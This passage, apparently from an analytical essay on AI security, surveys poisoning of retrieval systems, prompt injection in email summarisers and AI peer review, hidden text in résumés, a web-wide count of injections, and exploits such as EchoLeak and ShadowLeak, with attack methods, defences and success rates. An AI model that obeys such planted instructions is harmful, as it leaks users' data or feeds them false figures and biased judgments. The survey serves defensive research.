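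Later tests have used newer models, but their results don't simply update the 97% figure. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) ran five published poisoning attacks with six language models, including GPT-5 mini, on collections of 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. They wanted to locate the poisoned text after an error, so they mainly measured the tracing rather than the attacks. They also discuss recent benchmarks in which several attackers plant competing answers to the same question. Success rates measured with a single attacker can be misleading there, because if two rival companies each plant text naming their own product as the best, at most one can get the answer it wants.

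### Answers made vague instead of false

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a retrieval system respond fluently without answering the question. In one example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The poisoned system discusses the song, mentions conflicting accounts that the attacker invented, and never commits to an answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a soft failure. They suggest that developers have made such attacks easier by training models to hedge when sources disagree. Soft failures are harder to detect than refusals, which are easy to notice, or wrong answers, which can be checked. A user would probably blame gaps in the collection.

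The DEJA attack plants one document per question. The document repeats the question, then gives a passage full of relevant vocabulary, and ends with text that makes the matter seem unsettled. A language model writes many versions of this ending, and a second model rates how informative the resulting answers are. The attack keeps the versions whose answers come closest to the intended vagueness, revises and combines them, and repeats the process. The attacker can send questions to the system and read its answers, unlike the attacker in *PoisonedRAG*.

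Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 questions from each of three sets, choosing only those the system answered properly before the attack. With one retriever, 82% to 92% of answers became soft failures on Natural Questions, 94% to 98% on a set of financial questions, and 80% to 82% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The ranges cover Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. Outright refusals stayed below 2% on the first two sets and between 4% and 15% on HotpotQA.

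The attack optimises the same informativeness score that the experiment reports, which might inflate the results. Zhang and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings and other judging models and found them reliable. A bigger limitation is the age and size of the three models. Zhang and colleagues report that the documents also work on commercial models, but tested these on a limited scale.

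Three simple defences did little:

- Perplexity filtering was close to guessing on Natural Questions. If we pick one poisoned and one genuine document at random, the poisoned one had the higher perplexity 55% of the time. On the financial questions it was only 20%, so the poisoned documents there usually looked more normal than the genuine ones.
- Rewording the question lowered the share of soft failures on Natural Questions from 97% to 91%.
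- Retrieving more passages did not dilute the attack. When k rose from 4 to 10, the share of soft failures rose from 86% to 92% for Mistral 7B and from 97% to 99% for the smaller Llama 2.

The last result is surprising because the model had nine other passages available. It makes more sense if the planted document works as a comment on the others, because extra sources don't settle the matter once a document states that the sources conflict.

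### Filtering by relevance

Many filters look for signs of an attack, and fluent poison has few. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, propose to select relevant text instead, and to let attacks drop out as a side effect. Their filter cuts the retrieved text into spans of a sentence or more and looks for the set of spans with the highest value of

−½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 × V.

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the chosen spans, and V measures how widely the spans scatter around that average. The first term estimates mutual information, which is how much information the spans and the question share. Trying every set would take too long, so the filter gives each span a weight, improves the weights in 20 gradient steps and keeps the spans with the largest weights. It then puts the most relevant span first and instructs the model to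 answer only from this evidence.

Suppose that two honest spans have the same embedding and a similarity of 0.8 to the question. Together they score 0.51. An injected command to write a shoe advertisement is unrelated to the question and the other spans, so assume its embedding is at right angles to theirs. If it joins the set with equal weight, s falls to 0.72, V rises from 0 to 0.51, and the score drops to 0.16. The filter can therefore raise the score by removing the command. But if the third span is a false sentence on the same subject, with the same embedding as the honest two, the score stays at 0.51, and removing the sentence would not raise it.

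Phan and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which changes the answer to a question, from injection, which changes the task. Poisoned passages are therefore on topic by construction. MINE is meant for injection. Against a false passage, the instruction to use only the retained evidence would probably make the problem worse, because it makes the model less likely to use its own memory.

They tested the filter on 694 questions, each with a short text of at most a few hundred words and a version expanded to about 4,000 words. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. "Attacks" is the share of questions for which the model produced the output the attacker wanted.

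| Text and attack | No defence: correct | No defence: attacks | MINE: correct | MINE: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, five fixed attacks | 39.4% | 70.5% | 91.9% | 0.6% |
| Long, five fixed attacks | 29.9% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 0.4% |
| Short, adaptive attack | 13.7% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 4.8% |
| Long, adaptive attack | 2.9% | 98.9% | 65.1% | 23.2% |

On clean short texts, the filter hardly changed accuracy (92.2% against 92.5%). Simply ranking the spans by similarity and keeping the top five let through 7.6% of the fixed attacks, so the penalty for outliers and the joint choice of spans seem to matter.

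The adaptive attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings, wrapped the command in on-topic text so that the filter had to keep or drop both together, and planted one such span at each end of the document. Phan and colleagues conclude that MINE is the only defence in their comparison that stays usable under this attack. I think "usable" is too strong, because the system still followed the attacker's command on almost a quarter of long texts. On short texts, an older defence, repeating the user's request after the retrieved text, still gave 80.0% correct answers, with 16.3% of attacks succeeding. MINE did better in both settings, but the experiment tested only one adaptive design, and a persistent attacker could try others.

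### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed to limit the effect of the poisoned passages that will sometimes reach the model. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can affect only the answer from its own group, so it can't discredit passages in other groups the way a DEJA document does.

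The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. For example, a model might name the capital of Australia from each of ten passages separately, three of them poisoned. If the seven clean passages all lead to "Canberra", that answer gets at least seven of the ten votes, whatever the poisoned passages contain. This is the same kind of guarantee as the certificates for image classifiers, except that it assumes a limit on the number of corrupted passages instead of on the change to the pixels.

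To certify the answer in advance, the operator has to assume that an attacker can replace any m of the passages. Each replacement can move a vote from the right answer to a wrong one, which reduces the lead by up to two. The right answer is therefore safe if its original lead is more than 2m. If it starts with ten votes to none, it still wins by at least six to four after four replacements, but five could produce a tie.

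The guarantee can fail in several ways, even with only three poisoned passages:

- The honest passages may not contain the answer. If four of the seven discuss Australia without naming its capital, the vote is three to three.
- The model may phrase the right answer differently each time. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* mentions "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha", two names for the same mountain. If seven correct answers split three, two and two, no version of the right answer beats three identical wrong ones. RobustRAG therefore needs more flexible ways of combining texts than counting exact matches.
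- Larger groups give the model more context but make each poisoned passage more powerful. If the operator puts the ten passages into five pairs and the three poisoned ones land in different pairs, they can control three of the five votes.
- Some questions need facts from two passages, and a model that sees them separately can't answer.

The most serious problem is that the vote doesn't limit how many poisoned passages the retriever returns. An attacker who controls six of ten passages has the majority. The five poisoned texts per question in *PoisonedRAG* would be enough for a tie among ten passages, and could account for every vote if the system retrieved only five. Retrieving more passages can help, as long as the extra ones are unpoisoned and answer the question.

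*PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent defence with a proof of robustness, draws several subsets of three from the retrieved passages and combines their embeddings. Its default test retrieves eight passages and poisons 20% of them, rounded down, which is one passage. Of the 56 possible subsets of three, 35 don't contain it. With two poisoned passages, only 20 subsets would be clean, and with three, only 10. The default setting is therefore a fairly mild test, and its results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who plants five passages.

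Generating an answer from each retrieved document separately and taking a vote should be a natural defence against DEJA, because its single document would produce one vague answer among several definite ones. Zhang and colleagues tried six defences, but voting was not one of them.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If the defences fail, the operator still needs to find the poisoned text before it misleads the next user. Deleting whole passages also deletes any true information in them, so Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, tries to find the exact words responsible. It records each answer and the passages in the prompt. When someone reports a wrong answer, it hides parts of that prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears.

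In a worked example, the prompt contains a passage saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, another saying that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted note saying that the capital is Sydney. The model answers "Sydney". The system first hides that word in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the answer doesn't change, the system hides whole passages one at a time and finds that the planted note has the most influence on the answer. It repeats the procedure with the sentences in the note, then narrows the most influential sentence to the shortest stretch of text whose removal still changes the answer. It tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases per round, which keeps the amount of computation modest. It doesn't need access to the model's weights.

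Hiding one piece of text at a time works less well when the poison is redundant. If five planted passages all give the answer "Sydney", the model may give the same answer whichever one is hidden. RAGCharacter therefore keeps the first suspicious text hidden and searches again, for up to three rounds by default, but this may still leave some of the five passages in place.

The method also starts from a flagged answer and looks for retrieved text that supports it. A vague reply is hard to trace this way, because users may not report it and it contains no false name or date to search for. Tracing can't help the user who received the first wrong answer.

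Checking documents before they enter the collection could prevent that first error, but few studies focus on it. Among the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 of the 64 on attacks were mainly about poisoning the collection, while only 4 of the 56 on defences worked mainly at that stage. For a company handbook, an operator can restrict who adds documents and keep a record of each change. The operator of a system that searches the open web can't control who writes the pages.

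## Experiments on manipulated summaries

A tool that summarises a single email or web page can't use voting as a defence, because it has no other passages to compare. An attacker can do less damage through it than through an agent that can make payments, since they can only change what the user reads.

A summarisation tool may obey an instruction in the document, for example by ending the summary with praise for a café. It may leave out a fact that the user needed, which is hard to notice because every summary leaves out most of the original. Or it may repeat a false statement, which the user may believe more readily than in the original. The security company Permiso tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant with a doctored email, and the chat pane in Teams produced a normal summary with the attacker's content at the end. Permiso argues that people are less suspicious of a strange message in a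 neatly formatted summary panel than at the bottom of an email. That sounds plausible, but it would need to be tested in an experiment with users.

### A forged email thread

Forcepoint, another security company, published two experiments on email summaries in 2026. It sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its tests were simple enough to judge on their merits.

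In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes the first test, from August. He built an add-in for Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, which joined an email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The operator's instructions told the model only that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email. Outlook displayed 537 characters of the attacked email, but the model also received 472 hidden characters. The hidden notice gave a different invoice amount and date, and told the model not to mention the notice itself.

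Gibney decided in advance what to count, then had the clean and the attacked email summarised ten times each. All ten attacked summaries contained the false amount of 46,200 euros and the false date, and none of the clean summaries contained either. The attacked summaries also left out a person's name and a deadline of 21 August, both of which appeared in every clean summary, and none mentioned the hidden notice. The attack therefore produced all three kinds of failure, but because it combined invisible text with an instruction, Gibney could not tell whether either would have worked alone.

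*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a September test that used six emails. The genuine part of each email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for 8,650 euros. Each email also contained a forged message that looked like a second message in the thread, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject lines. The forged message gave the date as 3 September and the amount as 46,200 euros. It appeared in plain view, after 30 blank lines, or hidden, and each version came with or without an explicit instruction to the AI.

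Forcepoint had each email summarised ten times. 三村 (2026) reports in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* that all 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, including the ten for the email with no hidden text and no instruction. The instruction mainly affected what the summaries left out. In the three conditions that included it, all four true facts that Forcepoint was checking for disappeared. Putting 30 blank lines before the forged message, with no other trick, removed half of the correct information.

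Forcepoint's explanation is that the forged header lines indicated which information was newer. In ordinary mail, a later message in a thread often corrects an earlier one, so a summariser that prefers the latest figure will usually be right. An attacker can exploit this correlation, as with the office words in the spam filter.

三村 warns against treating the result as a vulnerability in Claude or Outlook, so a Claude model presumably wrote the summaries in this test too. The warning is justified because Forcepoint used invented data, one mail program and a summariser with no protection. It also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0. Ten runs of one email at that setting nearly repeat the same calculation, so the 60 runs are closer to six observations, all of them variants of a single email. They show that a false figure can enter a summary without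 any instruction, but we can't use them to estimate how often this would happen with a commercial product.

It is also debatable whether the model failed in the plain-view condition. A person who opened that email would see the forged message and might believe it, and a faithful summary should mention the 46,200 euros. The summary would be wrong if it presented that figure as the amount owed without saying that the email also gives another.

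Cruder attacks have worked on commercial products. TechSpot reported that Gemini, when summarising emails in Gmail, followed instructions that a sender had hidden in white, zero-size text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes an invoice email with a hidden request to add an "urgent" change of payment details to the summary. An employee might act on that summary and send the money, so the attack does not require the AI to make payments itself.

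### Papers with messages for AI reviewers

Larger experiments have studied scientific peer review, in which a referee summarises a paper and judges whether a journal or conference should accept it. Some referees now give this work to a chatbot, and some authors have responded by hiding requests for praise in their manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such requests have appeared in published papers.

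*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 trials with papers from two major AI conferences, all published before November 2022, when chatbots were not yet in wide use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) explains the procedure. The team hid instructions in white text in 100 papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web pages, as a referee would. Two of the five families of instruction were for dishonest authors or rivals, and asked for a favourable or a harsh review. The other three were for conference organisers who want to catch referees using AI, and told the chatbot to refuse the task, to send the user to a certain website, or to include a watermark, a set phrase in which some Latin letters had been swapped for identical-looking Cyrillic ones.

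ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of trials and Gemini in 86%. The table gives the success rate for four of the families.

| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| Harsh review | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| Refuse to review | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Insert a watermark | 90.3% | 88.8% |

Instructions at the beginning of a paper succeeded more often than those at the end, by 13.6 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10.0 for Gemini. The team also tested instructions written as internal notes and as system commands with priority levels. Both styles worked, though the commands worked slightly better on ChatGPT and the notes on Gemini. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it agreed with human judges on 95% of a sample.

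The favourable reviews are harder to interpret than the other results, because a chatbot might have praised the paper anyway. Torrielli compares the tone of the chatbots' reviews with that of human reviews of the same papers, using a standard score from −1 to 1. ChatGPT's favourable reviews averaged 0.967. Human reviews averaged 0.827 for accepted papers and 0.816 for rejected ones, so the score barely distinguishes papers the referees liked from those they didn't. The harsh reviews are more convincing, since they averaged 0.254 for ChatGPT and −0.007 for Gemini. The watermarks are also more convincing, because no chatbot would put Cyrillic letters into an English review by chance.

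The journal *Scientometrics* published a much larger version of the study in July 2026. Search Engine Journal reports 42,000 outputs from 100 papers, two chatbots, five families of instruction, three positions in the document and five repeated runs. These numbers multiply to only 15,000, so some families must have included several versions (14 versions in total would give 42,000). Requests for a favourable review, for a refusal and for a visit to a website succeeded more than 98% of the time on both chatbots. The watermark succeeded 94.3% of the time on ChatGPT and 88.2% on Gemini. Companies change their chatbots without notice, so changes in the products, as well as in the attacks, could explain the difference from the earlier trials.

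According to Journal Metrics, another experiment, published in *JAMA Network Open*, simulated medical peer review with leading commercial models. The acceptance rate was 0% without hidden text and between 99.2% and 100% with it.

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) got very different results when they used language models to grade papers. In about 40,000 trials, reported in *This is an Excellent Paper*, hidden instructions had a negligible effect on most of the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, since wordy instructions at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers did influence its grades. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible.

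Torrielli suggests that a model trained to follow instructions more carefully may also become better at following the wrong ones, which would make newer models easier to attack. Wanjura and colleagues found the opposite. Developers may have trained newer models specifically to resist hidden instructions, a possibility Torrielli's argument leaves out. But the experiments also differ in their tasks, models and wording, so we can't tell how much of the gap in results comes from any one of these factors.

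The negative result is also weaker evidence about security than the positive ones, because stronger attacks may succeed where simple ones fail, as adaptive attackers showed with GPT-OSS-20B.

There is less evidence on web pages. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* concerns shoppers who might paste a link into a chatbot and ask what they should know before buying. One of the twelve assistants obeyed a hidden line on the page, and three warned the user about it. This was a small test by a trade publication, so it gives no reliable rate, but it suggests that resisting an attack and reporting it are separate abilities. A user whose assistant silently ignores the hidden line gets a clean summary but doesn't learn of the attempted manipulation, which would be a good reason to distrust the rest of the page.

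Conference organisers now use this weakness themselves. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), hidden prompts in papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference helped its organisers identify hundreds of referees who had misused AI. Torrielli points out that the trap works in the same way as the attack, so a model that ignored all hidden instructions would also ignore those from the organisers.

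### Higher marks without an instruction

An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tests a method that rewords only the abstract and leaves the scientific content unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to know which model will review the paper. For a ten-page conference paper, the rewording takes about five minutes and costs about a dollar.

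The strongest version succeeded in about 38% of cases. It raised the acceptance rating by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The scores for soundness and significance also rose, although the research was the same. When the original AI review had recommended rejection, it succeeded more than 50% of the time. Regression to the mean may explain part of that higher rate, because a paper that happened to get an unusually low score tends to score higher on any second review.

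This is fairly close to a non-robust feature in an image. Clear, confident writing probably goes along with good research in ordinary papers, so a model that has learned this correlation will often be right. But an author can change the writing without changing the research. The effect is smaller than that of a successful hidden instruction, but a defender has much less to look for, because the new abstract contains no command or invisible text. Gal reports that it is hard to distinguish from normal editing. Most journals encourage authors to improve their abstracts, so it isn't obvious where a rule against this should begin.

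Job applicants seem to use a similar method. Search Engine Journal describes a study of 196,682 résumés in which about 1% contained hidden text for AI screening tools. More than 90% of that text contained no explicit instruction, only dense blocks of keywords. This makes it closer to planted content than to prompt injection, the researchers' term for it.

### A summariser that ignores every instruction

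Suppose a developer solved the problem in the earlier theorems and built a model that never followed an instruction inside a document. It should summarise an email containing an instruction as if the instruction were absent. In Forcepoint's experiment, the false amount and date still appeared in all 30 summaries of the three forged emails without an instruction. This suggests that the model would still repeat the false facts, although it would probably keep more of the true ones, which is a real improvement.

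Better training on text alone can't fully remove this limit. Suppose two emails use the same words to announce that the team lunch has moved to Friday, but one is true and the other is a lie. The summariser receives the same input in both cases, so it must repeat the new day with the same probability. If that probability is 95%, it passes on 95% of the lies, but lowering it to 5% means that it also suppresses 95% of the genuine changes.

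To treat the emails differently, the tool needs something that differs between them. Whatever rule it uses,

P(repeat, if genuine) − P(repeat, if forged) ≤ TV,

where TV is again the total variation distance, here between the information available to the tool in genuine cases and in forged ones. If the tool has only the text and the forger has copied the style of genuine messages perfectly, TV is 0. Now suppose that the tool can search the mailbox for the message quoted in a thread, and that it finds 95% of genuine quoted messages and 2% of forged ones. TV rises to 0.93. The tool could then repeat 95% of the genuine changes and only 2% of the forged ones.

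Real forgers are less careful than this, and a model may catch some of them by their mistakes. But attackers can use another language model to correct those mistakes, while a record in the recipient's own mailbox is harder for them to change.

A summariser can sometimes report a conflict without deciding which version is true. Forcepoint's emails contained both amounts, so an accurate summary could have said that the thread gives two different figures and named the apparent sender of each. This requires no outside evidence and would prompt the user to check before paying. The approach fails when the email contains only the false figure. It is also vulnerable to attacks like DEJA, which make a settled matter look disputed.

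### Checking a summary against its source and other records

Gibney recommends several precautions, including passing only the visible text to the model, separating the headers from the body, and comparing the summary with the source. He did not measure how well they work, and both Forcepoint tests deliberately used no protection. But we can infer from the test emails what each precaution could catch.

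Removing invisible text should defeat the August attack, because the false amount appeared only in the part that Outlook did not display. In the September test, it would help with the two emails whose forged message was hidden, but not with the other four, where the user can see it, if necessary by scrolling past 30 blank lines.

Citations help the reader check a claim against the document. If a summary links each figure to the sentence it came from, a link to invisible text would expose the August attack. A program could do the same check by searching the visible email for "46,200". In the plain-view email, however, the link would lead to a sentence that contains the amount, so the citation would be correct but the reader would still be misled, perhaps with more confidence than if there were no citation.

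Citations also don't reveal omissions, since a missing fact has no link to follow. To find omissions, the tool would have to list the amounts, dates and names in the email and look for each one in the summary. This would have caught the missing deadline in August. With a long document, though, it would also flag hundreds of harmless omissions, and somebody would have to decide which omissions matter.

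A source label shows the reader where a statement came from. The mail system records who delivered an email, but the sender can type any names and dates into the body. A summary panel could show the real sender's address and mark a quoted message as unconfirmed if the mailbox has no copy of it. This would also mark some genuine messages, such as when a colleague forwards a conversation that the user was not part of. The label also doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a supplier's account, because the false invoice then comes from the supplier's genuine address.

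To catch that fraud, someone has to compare the amount with a record that the attacker can't edit, such as the purchase order, or call the supplier on a number already on file. Companies keep such records for invoices, but a traveller who asks for a summary of hotel reviews has none to consult, and other review sites may contain the same planted claims. Checking also takes time, which people use summaries to save. A payment of 46,200 euros is worth the time to check, but hardly anyone would check every sentence in a morning's email.

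## Hidden instructions found on the web and in use

In most of the experiments on summaries, researchers wrote the hidden text themselves. To find out what other people put on their pages, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.org) and found thousands of instructions to AI systems. Site owners wrote many of these to keep AI systems off their pages.

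### A search for 3,963 phrases

The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They varied the wording until they had 3,963 phrases, which produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

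The study's total of 15,387 also includes 3,312 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found by searching directly for suspicious phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These results show more of the variety of injections but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

The method finds only explicit text that matches a known pattern. It can miss injections in other languages, disguised wording, text inside images, pages behind a login, and pages that a site serves only to AI visitors. It would also miss planted content. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. The choice of search phrases also affects which kinds of injection the method finds. In 99% of those it found, the author tries to replace the model's task outright, but a search for commands to ignore instructions will mostly find injections of this kind.

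Most people who write these injections seem to have copied from one another. Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections that shared most of their words into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies on 373 hosts, is a request for random numbers. Another is an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever. It appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the dataset, and almost always just once per host. The counts for one non-standard header field are nearly identical (1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts), so I suspect that a single operator or piece of server software produced almost all of these copies. The number of hosts is therefore a poor guide to how many people are planting injections.

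### Who writes them, and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in content that outsiders had published on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Khodayari and colleagues inferred each injection's aims from its wording. An injection can have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

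| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets, such as passwords for other software | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the dataset must carry injections of both kinds. A typical author may be a blogger who doesn't want AI companies to train on the blog and instructs any scraper (a program that copies pages in bulk) to produce rubbish. Whether that counts as an attack depends on who should decide how AI systems use the page. Site owners have long stated their wishes in a file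 called robots.txt, but AI agents don't consistently follow it.

The injections that identify AI visitors work like the traps that conference organisers set for referees. An employer might add a line to a job advertisement asking any AI system to start the application with a set phrase, so that the employer can identify applicants who used one. Other injections ask the AI system to open a particular page, so that the site's logs record the visit.

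Promotional injections are closer to what a user of a summariser should worry about. They included requests for positive reviews, links to other sites and top marks for a job candidate. But 542 of them were demands that the model cite the page as an authority, and 541 of those matched a template found on a single host. Attempts to steal information were rare, with 13 injections on 10 hosts.

### Text in headers, comments and pale type

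Slightly more than half of the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a header as genuine, reasonably assuming that nobody would put a tutorial there. Other injections were in comments in the page's code or in structured data intended for search engines. Altogether, 70% were in places that a browser never displays.

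The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues opened those pages in January 2026, a third of the injections were gone. Of the 2,939 they could still find, 92% were hidden, most often because the text was nearly the same colour as the background, covered by another element, or outside the visible area. They counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible web pages. Many people can read text slightly below that limit, so some of these injections may have been faint but readable.

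Among the pages with injections that also had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one in that copy. That fits a permanent site setting better than a short criminal campaign. Activity may have grown since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis, also based on Common Crawl, that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

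### What 13 models did with the pages

Khodayari and colleagues then drew 100 different injections at random, took one page for each, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms:

- plain text, with all the markup stripped out;
- HTML, the page's source code;
- a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it;
- the raw response from the server, including the headers.

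This produced 5,200 trials, and people read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page. The last column of the table excludes trials in which the model produced no usable answer.

| Form of the page | Followed the injection | No usable answer | Followed, among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
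| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The failures occurred because long HTML and raw responses overflowed some models' context windows. Khodayari and colleagues warn against counting these failures as resistance to injection. Excluding them barely narrows the gap, but the small models followed injections most often and also failed most often, so the failures could hide part of their weakness.

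On plain text, the three models with at most 8 billion parameters followed 8.0% of the injections. The other groups of models averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%. Across all four forms, the largest open models (1.2%) did slightly worse than the medium-sized ones (0.6%), so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

Khodayari and colleagues think that markup helps because it reveals that the text is hidden, whereas in plain text an invisible line looks like any other sentence. This is plausible, but the trials don't isolate the cause. Markup also makes the input much longer, which might dilute the injection, and a snapshot may leave out hidden text. Stripping a page down to its text normally discards headers and comments, so if some of the 100 injections were in such places, the models never received them in the plain-text trials and followed more than 3.9% of those they did receive.

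The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six cases, a model identified the injection but still followed it, for instance by warning about the page and then switching to German, as the injected text instructed. A summary that contains a warning can therefore still be affected by the injection.

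These rates are far below the 78% and 86% that Torrielli and colleagues measured for hidden instructions in scientific papers. The models and products differ, and so do the purposes of the instructions. Torrielli's team wrote instructions for a chatbot reviewing a paper, whereas most hidden instructions on the web are fixed, widely copied text meant for scrapers. A request for random numbers is also easy to recognise as out of place in a summary. The trials measure how summarisers handle text already on the web, and someone who wrote instructions for one particular tool could expect to succeed more often.

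### Demonstrations on commercial products

EchoLeak is the best-known demonstration of an attack on a commercial assistant. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's mail and documents, send out confidential information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the steps. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. When Copilot retrieves the email during its work, it follows the instructions, collects data from elsewhere in the company's files, and encodes the data in a web request that the attacker can observe. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything.

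Each step uses something that Copilot needs for its normal work: reading mail from strangers, searching internal files and making outgoing requests. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it a "real-world" exploit in the subtitle of *EchoLeak*, which is accurate in that the product was in commercial use, although the only known attackers were the researchers.

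ShadowLeak worked similarly against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected the tool to Gmail. An email contained a hidden instruction for the tool to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The tool ran on the provider's servers, so the request might leave no trace on the user's computer or in the employer's security logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. Here too there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

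In December 2025, researchers at the company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Vincent, a legal assistant made by vLex. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, they hid text in a document as an invented quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, a fake login screen appeared over the chat, and anything typed there went to the attacker. The request was ordinary, and Vincent copied the text as it was supposed to. The harm came from the program that displayed the answer. vLex has since fixed the flaw.

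These three cases show that the attacks worked on commercial products, but not how many people have tried them for gain.

### Authors, applicants and advertisers

Most evidence of attempts by people with something to gain comes from documents that others could search. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. According to the list in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), seven of the preprints used exactly the same short demand for a positive review, and three shared a sentence recommending acceptance for the paper's novelty and rigour.

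Nobody has shown that any of the 18 changed a referee's verdict. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of the demands, which asks for a positive review without any criticism. The model's review was favourable but still mentioned weaknesses, and the same model had also written a very favourable review without the hidden text. A good review is therefore not enough to establish that a hidden instruction worked. This result applies to one demand in one setting, and other hidden instructions have raised scores in controlled tests.

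The study mentioned earlier, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has much more data: 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Its detector finds text that software can extract but a person can't see, then uses a language model to check whether the text looks like deliberate manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, though manual checks suggest about 14% of such flags were false alarms.

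Zhang and colleagues consider the resulting 1% a conservative lower bound, because they found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed. But a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of almost 3% among passed résumés, and at that rate the missed cases would outnumber the detected ones.

They write in their abstract that such résumés have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. Their longest series only partly fits this description. The share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The early figures predate the general use of language models in hiring, but applicants were already hiding lists of skills to get past keyword searches, much as spammers added office words to their messages. Only about 140 of the flagged résumés contained an explicit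 instruction to an AI system, or one résumé in 1,400.

Detectors built to find such instructions do badly on other hidden text. Two published detectors found only 7% and 5% of the manipulated résumés in a test set. A list of programming languages reads the same whether it is visible or hidden, so a detector cannot tell from the text alone that it was hidden. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

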